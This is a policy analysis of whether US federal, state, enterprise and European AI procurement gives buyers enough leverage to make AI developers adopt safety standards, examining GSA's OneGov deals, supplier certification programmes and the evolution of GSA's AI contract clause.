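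Now that agencies pay by the token, however, the number of users is a poor guide to revenue. Someone with access may never log in, and a programmer who runs AI agents all day can use far more tokens than a colleague who drafts an occasional email. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes a Forrester analyst who warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of costs.

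Growth in use is more informative than revenue. Anthropic says that federal civilian agencies' use of Claude grew about 20-fold in a year. The company's annualized revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, so government use may have kept pace with the rest of its business. Agencies paid almost nothing for Claude during most of that time, so their growing use added little revenue.

### Contractors and resellers

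A flowdown term can also apply to the AI that contractors buy for their government work. The government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). The share of this money that contractors spend on AI models is unknown. If it were 1%, they would spend $7.9 billion, or about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue.

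The GSA AI clause covers much less. GSA oversees about $126 billion in products and services. If contractors spent 1% of that on AI, it would equal 0.8% of the two companies' revenue. That 1% is probably too high for a company that builds ships or cleans offices, and the clause applies only where a language model processes government data.

A rule also rarely puts all these sales at risk. Anthropic told a court that the Defense Department's designation could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. But that estimate is for a ban, which makes contractors leave. They would have no such reason to leave a vendor that complied with a documentation rule.

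When an agency buys AI through a reseller or cloud provider, the records may list the payment under that company's name. A search for contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic would then miss the payment, and adding the reseller's sales to the developer's would count the same money twice.

None of these measures includes the government's influence on customers it has no contract with. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the government's attitude as a risk to the company's relationships with commercial customers. Some of that risk comes from the government's power to regulate. In June 2026, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, a step that no purchasing standard could have required.

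| Measure | Yearly amount | Share of revenue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments implied by Anthropic's GSA agreement | $0.7 billion | 0.8% of Anthropic's | Includes state and local governments |
| All federal contracts that mention AI | $2.8 billion | 1.9% of both companies' | Much of it goes to other firms |
| Contractors' AI purchases under GSA contracts | $1.3 billion | 0.8% of both companies' | Assumes 1% of contract value |
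| All federal contractors' AI purchases | $7.9 billion | 5% of both companies' | Same assumption; no single rule covers them all |

### What shares of this size can support

A vendor with Anthropic's revenue and serving costs equal to 50% of that revenue would have a yearly profit P of about $40 billion. For each share, the table shows the most a requirement could cost and still be worth meeting, if the vendor can't make a separate version and would lose all the government's business by refusing.

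| Government's share of profit | Highest yearly compliance cost if other customers don't mind | Highest loss of other customers' profit if compliance costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $120 million | 0.25% |
| 0.8% | $320 million | 0.8% |
| 2% | $800 million | 2% |
| 5% | $2 billion | 5.2% |

Even the lowest share could pay for documentation, incident reports and much outside testing. The vendor is so large that these costs hardly affect the threshold. But if a requirement cost the vendor 1% of its profit from other customers, it would lose $400 million, more than the government's business is worth to it in the first two rows. The government therefore buys enough to make a large developer disclose and test, but probably not enough to make it sell all its customers a model they like less.

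This limit is tighter if the vendor can sell the government a separate version. If that version costs $30 million a year, the vendor will prefer it to any change in its main product that would reduce its profit from other customers by more than 0.08%. Anthropic already sells Claude for Government, so adding a requirement to that version might cost much less than $30 million.

In the race calculation, buyers needed a share of at least 14% to attract even one safe vendor when unsafe ones move 1.5 times as fast. All of these estimates are well below that, and only the most generous one reaches the low end of the green procurement range, about 3.5%.

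### Selling to the government for a dollar

For about a year, the government's direct payments to some of these vendors were close to zero. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates government-wide prices directly with technology companies. In August 2025, it announced prices of $1 per agency for ChatGPT Enterprise and $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini for Government, regardless of how many employees used the product.

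OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging for use. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* price list (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI) showed 50% off OpenAI's tokens until December 2028 and 40% off Anthropic's until January 2029. Neither token agreement commits agencies to a minimum purchase. Google still charged $0.47 per agency, xAI $0.42 and Perplexity $0.25, in offers due to end in February or March 2027.

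At a dollar per agency, a vendor loses money on every question an employee asks, so a formula based on current profit gives the government a negative share. But vendors signed these agreements voluntarily, so they must have expected benefits worth at least the cost of serving the agencies. A better estimate of g would include the profit vendors expect from later sales, the value of a government endorsement, and the value of access to officials.

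Vendors clearly offered the discounts partly to win later sales, since OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies for their usage. Quartz argued at the time of the Microsoft agreement that vendors were buying loyalty and would recover the discount at renewal. A buyer can threaten to withhold those later purchases, but only until its employees depend on the product.

Jessica Tillipman centred her criticism on this. She noted that federal purchasing rules warn about vendors that price below cost to win a customer, and said that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". At a university webinar that FedScoop covered, she said that the deals may not tie agencies to a product technically, but that people who have built their work around one tend to stay with it. She advised agencies to secure terms and build the capacity to walk away before the discounts ended. Edwards (2025) objected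 in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the $1 deals would concentrate power in a few companies and leave the government dependent on them if a system failed or leaked data.

GSA's main argument is that agencies have more bargaining power when they buy together. Laura Stanton, who runs its acquisition service, said that agencies buying separately get different terms and negotiate without the whole government's buying power. Another GSA official, Birgit Smeltzer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement* that standard terms also give agencies consistent safeguards. The low prices let agencies try products before committing to a long purchase. GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, but the true figure may be lower because many agencies might have bought far less at full price.

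The renewals give each side some support. Agencies went from paying almost nothing to paying half price or more, as the critics expected. But they got discounts for more than two years with no minimum purchase, and OpenAI's agreement includes GSA's AI terms. For designing a standard, GSA's case for pooling is the stronger part of its argument, because no single agency's share of the market would give it much leverage. The low price reduced GSA's leverage, since it had little money to withhold in the year when agencies were least dependent on the vendors.

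### Buying from a few sellers

A buyer can credibly threaten to switch vendors only if it has acceptable alternatives. Parekh calls the frontier a "two-horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic, and GSA's price list includes only three other companies that sell AI assistants. If every vendor on the list failed a safety requirement, agencies would have to waive it or give up tools that their staff use every day. In the race calculation, a buyer that would waive the requirement has more difficulty getting even one vendor to comply.

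Agencies may have even less choice further down the supply chain. Eyre writes in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that agencies can hire many contractors for AI services, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud computing beneath those services. These three companies have also invested in model developers. Eyre warns that government contracts can entrench such firms further. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that GSA made its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026.

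Agencies can still switch models. By June 2026, less than four months after its dispute with Anthropic came to a head, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). The department had prepared for this by giving awards to four developers in 2025, which Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* describes as a way to avoid lock-in. Even so, it had relied on one provider so heavily that it announced it would no longer be "single-threaded". Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) describes an industry proposal that would help other agencies switch by keeping their data and software portable between models.

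The government may have more influence over smaller developers than over the two leaders. If a developer with $2 billion in other sales won the $0.7 billion a year that governments might pay Anthropic, that money would make up about a quarter of its revenue. A smaller developer might then have good reason to meet a safety standard that the leaders could ignore without losing much, as long as its model was good enough for agencies to use.

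## Adding enterprise, state and foreign buyers

US federal, state and local governments together provide about 0.8% of Anthropic's revenue, and probably a smaller share of its profit. Companies and foreign governments buy far more AI. How much they could add to the government's influence depends on whether they all ask for the same thing.

### Three buyers with one standard or three

Suppose three companies each provide 4% of a vendor's $1 billion yearly profit, or $40 million. Meeting a standard costs the vendor $40 million a year. If it changes its main product to comply, it also loses 2% of its profit from customers who didn't ask for the change. Offering a separate compliant version instead costs an extra $30 million a year. The threshold share is then 5.9%, so at least two of the three companies must require the standard before the vendor gains by complying.

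| Situation | Refuse | Change the main product | Make a separate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer has a standard | $960 million | $941 million | $930 million |
| Three buyers share one standard | $880 million | $942 million | $930 million |
| Three buyers have three unrelated standards | $880 million | $822 million | $845 million |

The vendor refuses a single buyer because compliance would cost $40 million, as much as that buyer's business is worth, even before other customers react. When buyers share a standard, the same $40 million protects $120 million of profit, so the vendor changes its main product.

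With three unrelated standards, the vendor pays $40 million three times to protect the same $120 million, and its best option is to refuse all three buyers. Meeting only one standard would leave it with $862 million, still less than if it refused all three. These figures assume that costs and lost sales can be added together across standards, and that each buyer dislikes the other two buyers' requirements as much as everyone else does.

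A shared standard also makes a separate version less attractive. If a vendor builds one standard into its main product, annoying other customers costs it about $18 million, less than the $30 million for a separate version. With three different standards, that cost rises to about $58 million, so a vendor that decided to satisfy all three buyers would put their requirements into one strict edition and leave its main product alone.

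Even standards that only partly overlap could make the strict edition more profitable than refusing, if the overlap cut the combined compliance bill from $120 million to less than about $85 million. To change the main product, the buyers would also have to agree on the features that annoy other customers.

Sharing the compliance bill makes little difference for the largest developers. A $40 million bill is only 0.1% of the $40 billion yearly profit on sales estimated earlier for Anthropic. But if a requirement also cost such a developer 1% of its profit from other customers, the threshold would rise to about 1.1% of its profit. Three buyers that each account for 0.4% could reach that together. At the serving costs assumed earlier, each would have to spend about $320 million a year on that developer's models, which few companies are likely to do.

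### What large companies require

Some of the best-known corporate demands are only requests. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, asked companies that sell software over the internet to make it secure by default. He also asked for continuous evidence that their security controls work, instead of annual checks. His main concern was software that connects directly to a bank's internal data, and he mentioned AI agents only as one of several technologies that make this riskier. He set no deadline, penalty or test of model behaviour, so there is no way to tell which suppliers have complied.

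Microsoft's supplier programme covers companies worldwide that use AI systems in their work for Microsoft, and new suppliers can't start work until they comply, according to the company's *SSPA* page. The *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to get independent assurance as well as complete a yearly self-attestation. A supplier can pay an assessor to check it against Microsoft's AI requirements, or submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline for its self-attestation, Microsoft's purchasing system blocks new orders that fall under the programme. The guide gives no figures for how many suppliers have passed.

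Microsoft (2026) lists 13 AI requirements for suppliers. Their incident plans must state how long it would take to switch off a feature or restore an earlier version of the system. Suppliers must assess risks every year, keep a record of reported failures such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and document their defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). They must also report error rates for each intended use.

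Most of these requirements concern management, and suppliers can satisfy them with documents. Even the rule on error rates lets the supplier decide how many errors are acceptable. The requirement closest to a standard for behaviour is that if evidence shows a system is unfit for an intended use, the supplier must stop advertising that use, warn existing customers, and either fix the problem or withdraw the system.

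In its March 2026 update to its supplier requirements, Microsoft stopped requiring suppliers to red-team their AI systems (attack them in search of weaknesses) and deal with what they found before deployment, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide from a firm that assesses suppliers. The update also banned certain uses of AI and expanded the independent checks for companies that develop or deploy AI systems. More suppliers may therefore face an outside check, but the check covers less of how their systems behave under attack.

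#### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organization's system for managing AI, including its policies and risk assessments and who is responsible for them. Microsoft holds a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and describes the certificate as independent confirmation that it has what it needs to manage the risks of developing and running Copilot. Two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one vendor's model indicates when its answers are uncertain and the other's presents guesses as facts.

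The standard's main advantage for buyers is that one certificate can satisfy many of them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the organizations that issue certificates, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). These rules should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare.

#### A standard for AI agents with insurance attached

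AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. It was introduced in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the company comparing AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an audit report that business customers often request from software vendors. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified.

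LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, says certified companies undergo an audit of their policies and safeguards, along with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The tests cover problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. BSI, the British standards organization, audits the operational side. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*.

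The companies with certificates include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. LRQA also names the software companies UiPath and Intercom as early adopters. A certificate applies to the agent, so a company could pass by adding its own safeguards to another developer's model. The model itself would stay the same in other products.

AIUC's several roles are a concern. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance based on the result, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from the AI security company Mindgard. AIUC earns more if more companies pass, but as an insurer it also loses money if certified agents cause expensive accidents, though only for harms that the insurance covers. UiPath and ElevenLabs also gave technical advice on the standard before adopting it.

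Mindgard says that Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase also contributed to AIUC-1. But Microsoft's supplier guide doesn't list AIUC-1 among the certificates it accepts for AI systems, and Opet's letter came out before the standard. Advising on a standard is a much smaller commitment for a buyer than refusing products that don't meet it.

### Whether companies choose safety over features

Opet's letter is some evidence that customers have not rewarded security enough. He writes that fierce competition has led software vendors to put new features ahead of robust security. If most customers had switched to more secure products, competition should have led vendors to put security first. As a security chief, he has reason to emphasize the problem, but his bank is also a customer of these vendors.

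He also writes that companies have little choice but to rely on a few leading providers. JPMorgan did cut itself off from some suppliers after security incidents, so a vendor can lose access to a customer because of poor security. But those suppliers had already won the bank's business.

Companies that pay for an AIUC-1 certificate presumably expect it to help them sell products or get insurance. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports ElevenLabs' claim that its certificate allowed leading insurers to cover its agents. The article also says that employees at more than 75% of Fortune 500 companies use ElevenLabs' technology. Most of these customers probably didn't insist on a certificate, since it is unlikely that so many started using the technology only after ElevenLabs got one.

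None of this shows how much extra companies would pay for a safer model, or how much capability they would give up. A more informative study would compare how often certified and uncertified agents win similar contracts, after accounting for price and performance.

AIUC-1 and Microsoft's programme both give a lot of attention to failures that hurt the customer, including hallucinations and data leaks. Companies have more reason to pay to prevent these than to prevent harm to outsiders, such as an attack that someone else plans using the same model.

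### State, local and European buyers

The GovAI Coalition has grown from more than 150 member agencies in 2024 to over 600 public bodies, and more than 50 vendors also take part. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors usually have to complete a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition mostly checks the answers for completeness rather than accuracy.

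The FactSheet reduces the work of dealing with many small buyers because a vendor can give them all the same answers. But the coalition is much looser than the three-buyer group in the example. Members make their own purchases and decide how to use the answers, and a vendor that gives a vague answer may still win the contract. Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet, so the coalition's membership alone overstates how much purchasing depends on it.

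California has more purchasing power than any city. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state departments to recommend new certifications for AI vendors within 120 days. The certifications would cover illegal sexual content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026). Vendors would attest to their policies and explain them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The certifications would therefore mainly test whether a vendor has documented safeguards.

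A vendor that fails a California state purchasing standard can still sell to every private customer in the state. California's AI order also lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to revisit existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* predicted that the standards would control access to the world's fourth-largest economy from 28 July, but that date was the deadline for recommendations.

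California may have trouble enforcing new terms because its agencies have not always kept track of the AI they use. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that state officials found six high-risk systems in use a year after reporting none.

Better checks may come from outside the purchasing process. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives a state agency until May 2027 to publish criteria for approving independent organizations that verify AI safety. Other buyers could then ask for a report from an approved organization instead of setting up their own tests.

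In November 2026, California went further and recommended mandatory safety standards and independent testing for AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If these recommendations became law, they would bind even developers that sell nothing to the state, so the state's influence would no longer depend on its share of their sales.

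European public buyers can use model contract clauses when they buy AI. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for others. The full version requires suppliers to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow human oversight and meet appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. It therefore covers performance as well as management, but the buyer still has to specify what level of accuracy is enough.

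The clauses are voluntary and closely follow the AI Act. For high-risk systems, they mostly turn legal duties into contractual ones that a buyer can enforce itself. The lighter version could change vendors' behavior more, because it applies some of the same ideas where the law requires less.

### Where the demands match federal ones

Buyers agree most on what information vendors should provide. OMB's list of minimum documents, the GovAI FactSheet, Microsoft's requirements and the EU clauses all cover a system's purpose or expected use, so a vendor could reuse much of the same material for all of them. Buyers also agree to some extent on notices. GSA wants notice of changes that weaken a model's guardrails, and Microsoft wants notice of changes in what a system does or how reliably it works. One internal process could produce both notices, even though the deadlines and triggers differ.

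Cleary Gottlieb also considers California's demands on illegal content largely consistent with federal policy, but sees possible conflict over bias. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump warned that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to "produce false results". California asks vendors to show how they govern the risk of bias but doesn't prescribe outputs, so a vendor may be able to satisfy both governments with the same model, as long as neither objects to the policies the vendor describes to the other.

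California and the federal government differ more openly over which companies to trust. Newsom's March order tells the state's information security chief to review new federal supply chain risk designations. If the chief finds one improper, state agencies may keep buying from that company. Ropes & Gray links this provision to the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. If state agencies did keep buying, their purchases would partly offset the federal pressure on the company.

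### Obstacles to acting together

#### Free-riding

In the example, two of the three buyers are enough to make the vendor change its main product. The third can drop the standard, keep buying whatever is cheapest or most capable, and still get the improved product later. If two buyers reason this way, the last one has only 4% and the vendor refuses to change the product.

A separate version would solve this problem because only the buyers that insisted on it would get it, but the rest of the market would not benefit. Buyers that want to change the main product therefore have to accept that others will benefit without helping.

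Free-riding does less damage when the shared product is information. The GovAI Coalition keeps a registry of FactSheets that vendors have completed. Some are public, so a city can read those answers without joining the coalition or creating more work for the vendor. A refusal to buy is harder to share because each buyer has to give up a useful product.

Each buyer could promise to enforce the standard only once the group's purchases accounted for, say, 6% of a vendor's profit, so that nobody would have to give up a good product while the group was too small to influence the vendor. Buyers would need reliable information about one another's spending, which vendors and buyers usually keep private.

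#### Competition law

A promise like that could create legal problems if the buyers compete with each other. If several banks agree not to buy from a vendor, their agreement may look like an illegal boycott, even if their reason is safety. In the US, whether it is legal often depends on the group's market power and on whether the agreement has a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court took this approach to a purchasing cooperative in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985).

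The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat joint purchasing as unlikely to create market power if the participants' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. A group with 12% of AI purchases would meet the first condition, but a group with the 25% needed to make every vendor safe in the race calculation would not. Exceeding the limit doesn't make an agreement illegal.

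The safer approach is to publish a standard and let each buyer decide whether to use it. Opet did something similar when he urged other customers to reject risky software connections until vendors offered better ones. But if each company can still buy from vendors that don't meet the standard, vendors have less reason to expect the group to refuse them.

Vendors can also misuse a shared standard. In the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. Buyers who let the leading AI developers write their standard could end up excluding smaller competitors with safer products.

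#### Different political aims

Governments may not want to combine their demands. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents Newsom's procurement order as a response to a federal government that is dismantling contracting standards. The Trump administration, meanwhile, is looking for state AI laws to challenge. Neither side would gain much politically by adopting the other's terms, even where they want similar documents.

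Contradictory requirements encourage vendors to make separate versions. Suppose one buyer that accounts for 4% of the example vendor's profit requires a feature, and another that accounts for 4% forbids it. If the vendor sold only one version, it would lose one of these buyers and $40 million in profit. It could keep both by spending $30 million on a second version, and would probably sell everyone else whichever version they preferred. If the two buyers had limited their common standard to things both wanted, such as accurate error rates and prompt incident reports, their combined 8% of profit would have been enough to change the main product.

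## What US federal AI contracts now require

White House policy sets out what US agencies should ask of AI vendors, and contracts that many agencies use include the GSA AI clause. These rules can affect which vendors succeed only through the traits they reward. Most of the current rules reward control over data, American ownership and political neutrality. A few concern safety, but they mostly require vendors to report problems and do not set a minimum level of safety.

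### Policy from the White House

OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, is mainly about getting good value and keeping control of government data. Contracts must bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. Agencies should also avoid depending on one vendor, and buy American AI where they can. These terms favour vendors that keep each customer's data separate, support open formats and develop their products in the US, but they don't require a vendor's model to be honest.

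For uses with serious consequences, such as decisions about benefits, M-25-22 refers agencies to a companion memorandum that requires testing before deployment and an impact assessment. The agency is responsible for both and asks the vendor for whatever it needs to complete them.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It sets two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or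 can readily see them.

Because of that exception, the neutrality principle partly rewards disclosure. A developer that publishes its model's instructions on abortion arguably has a better defence than one that gives its model the same instructions in secret. The order does not define "ideological dogma", so vendors must guess which answers officials will object to.

OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, turned the two principles into contract requirements. Besides the minimum documents described earlier, OMB lists further information that an agency may request, depending on how it plans to use the model:

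- training steps that affect whether outputs are factual, and instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information
- the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block
- results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions
- any training outside the US, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

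An agency that weighed honesty scores when choosing a vendor would be selecting for how a model tends to behave. But each agency decides whether to ask for the scores, and OMB sets no minimum score. The list also includes red-teaming, but only as a way to find biased outputs.

M-26-04 has several exemptions besides the one for national security systems. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence, although they should check such models before using them. The memo also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights.

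Agencies had to update their procedures by 11 March 2026, and these must also give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend one, so vendors with older contracts come under the policy gradually.

### The March draft of the GSA clause

GSA released the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, five days before OMB's deadline. The draft went well beyond the two principles. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under it, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

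The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model might still have refused some requests because of its training. But a vendor could not have used its own usage policy to block an agency's legal request. Other things being equal, vendors with fewer limits on use would have found it easier to comply. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk over similar limits the month before.

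The same draft would have required vendors to notify the government if they weakened a model's safety guardrails, even though the government could override many of the guardrails vendors had chosen.

Several other terms were nearly as broad. The draft banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. It made the contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI, subcontractor or not. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, and the draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. If the government terminated a contract because the vendor had violated the principles, the vendor had to pay reasonable shutdown costs, but the draft imposed no such liability for an unsafe model.

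Procurement lawyers objected to the process as well as the content. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that GSA had released the clause in an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, with a short comment period and without the traditional rulemaking process. GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April but told contractors it would not formally respond to their comments.

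GSA can add a clause to thousands of existing contracts at once. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that Schedule contractors would have 60 days to accept the new terms or risk losing their contracts.

### The June draft and the response

GSA published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA removed the March version's licence for any lawful purpose and its ban on refusals. Under the new draft, the government could use the AI only for the purposes in the contract, and only through commercially available features.

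GSA also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" LLMs under US control. Contractors could use incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, if these created no risk of foreign control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further protections for vendors, including trade secret protection and a chance to fix a violation before termination.

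The June draft was stricter on political neutrality. GSA deleted the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles. It dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but listed ways a vendor might introduce ideological content, from the choice of training data to system prompts. Pullin and colleagues warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices.

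GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that many industry objections were about who would be responsible for a model. The draft divided the supply chain into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and gave each its own flowdown terms. Nvidia argued that a company that publishes an open model may never see government data or know that a contractor is using its model. Such a publisher couldn't meet the flowdown terms, so the clause would exclude its model from government work.

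Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. It said that holding a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control was "irrational", and that GSA had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, also wrote that contractors generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality. PSC, another contractors' group, asked GSA to phase in the clause and reduce the compliance burden (PSC 2026).

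Palantir's objection is persuasive for duties that require retraining a model, since only someone with access to the weights can do that. It is weaker for the choice of model, because a platform provider that can't retrain a model to be more honest can still offer a different one that is. Holding the provider responsible would give it a reason to make that change. Standards can therefore affect which models resellers offer, as long as the resellers have alternatives.

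Civil society groups were more concerned about political pressure. In a joint letter to GSA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn named the "unbiased AI principles" as one of their main concerns.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a decision to depart from a procurement regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA's contracting staff could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. According to Will, the deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal regulation, which will involve another round of public comments. GSA has not said when that will happen.

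| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor provides or uses under a Multiple Award Schedule contract | LLMs that process government data under any GSA contract; common products such as word processors exempt | LLM products the government buys, if they handle its data; document and productivity tools included, contractors' internal tools exempt |
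| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on vendor policy | Only the purposes in the contract; ban on refusals removed | No reported change from June |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Must "ensure" that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; some documentation and testing for neutrality remain |
| Foreign and open models | Foreign AI banned, including open-source components | Maximum use of US-controlled LLMs; some foreign components allowed | No foreign-control flowdown for fully open models or open-source components; open-weight models get no exception |
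| Flowdown | Contractor responsible for every AI provider | Separate terms for four roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The exception for open models covers only fully open ones, meaning that the developer makes the architecture, weights, code and training data available for inspection. Many well-known open models come with public weights but no training data, so they don't qualify.

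#### Duties to report

A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The seven-day notice rule covers changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails, as well as changes that materially increase bias in its outputs, loosen its behavioural constraints, or make it less truthful or capable. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any negative effects the vendor found.

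Zava points out that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may already be using the altered model. This also gives vendors an incentive to test less, because a vendor that tests each update carefully will find more problems to report than one that hardly tests.

The notice duty covers changes, so a vendor doesn't have to report that a model was already unsafe when the agency bought it. If vendor A relaxes a guardrail that vendor B never had, only A has to send a notice, even if A's model is still safer.

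Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old one, for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. If another company controls the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's retirement notice. The contractor must then make its best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available.

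#### Accuracy, testing and suspension

The contractor must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" its LLM to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions. It also "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The wording does not make clear whether reasonable efforts are enough to meet this last duty.

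The government may run its own automated tests for truthfulness, safety, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Contractors must make their best efforts to provide tools for testing the same system that government employees use, so a vendor can't satisfy the clause by offering a special copy for the tests.

The final wording lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. This gives it more freedom than the June draft, which allowed suspension until the vendor fixed its performance problems. GSA also gave vendors more protection on cost by capping their liability for decommissioning at 25% of the value of the affected order if GSA terminates a contract for cause.

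For AI agents, contractors must provide a summary of the steps the system records, such as which model it used, which sources it retrieved and who had access for review. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

### What the clause rewards

The main provisions fall into five groups:

| Subject | Main provisions | What helps a vendor comply |
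|---|---|---|
| Data control | Limits on access to government data; deletion when the contract ends | Separate storage and good records |
| Supply-chain origin | Rules on foreign ownership and control; vetting of subcontractors | US control and few foreign suppliers |
| Political neutrality | Documents on request; tests for bias and ideological content | Answers that officials consider neutral |
| Accuracy | Reasonable efforts at factual accuracy; acknowledging uncertainty; notice if truthfulness declines | A model that is accurate and admits what it doesn't know |
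| Safety | Notice of weaker guardrails; government tests; summaries of agents' actions | Stable safeguards and detailed logs |

Only a small part of the clause concerns whether a model behaves safely. Nearly three of the nine pages in the March draft were about data and intellectual property. The word "safety" appeared twice in that draft, in the duty to report weaker guardrails and in the list of things the government may test. Both provisions are in the final clause. None of the contractor's main duties requires a model to reach a particular level of safety, such as resisting a given share of jailbreak attempts.

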